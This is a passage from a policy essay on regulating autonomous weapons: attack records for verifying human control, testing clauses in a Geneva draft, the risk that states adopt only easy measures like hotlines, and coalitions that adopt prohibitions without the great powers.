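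Measures proposed for one purpose can also serve others. The attack records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for checking human control would also help investigators establish who approved an unlawful strike, and help two navies work out why a boat behaved unexpectedly. The August draft in Geneva required states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and changing conditions. If a version of that clause became law, the tests would also make accidental encounters less likely.

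One risk of a package is that governments adopt only the easy part. A state that wanted to avoid restrictions might offer a hotline and describe the result as balanced. The European experience suggests keeping the negotiations separate, so that states can make progress on notifications without waiting for a treaty or treating the notifications as a substitute for one. Each informal text could also set a date on which its members must decide whether to tighten it or make part of it binding.

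The states that want a treaty need not wait for the great powers to accept the whole package. They could adopt the two prohibitions among themselves, write them into their purchasing contracts and refuse to let allies use prohibited weapons from their territory. A host government that refused an ally's drones would risk a serious dispute with the country that protects it. The United States and China could separately agree on rules for their own vessels.
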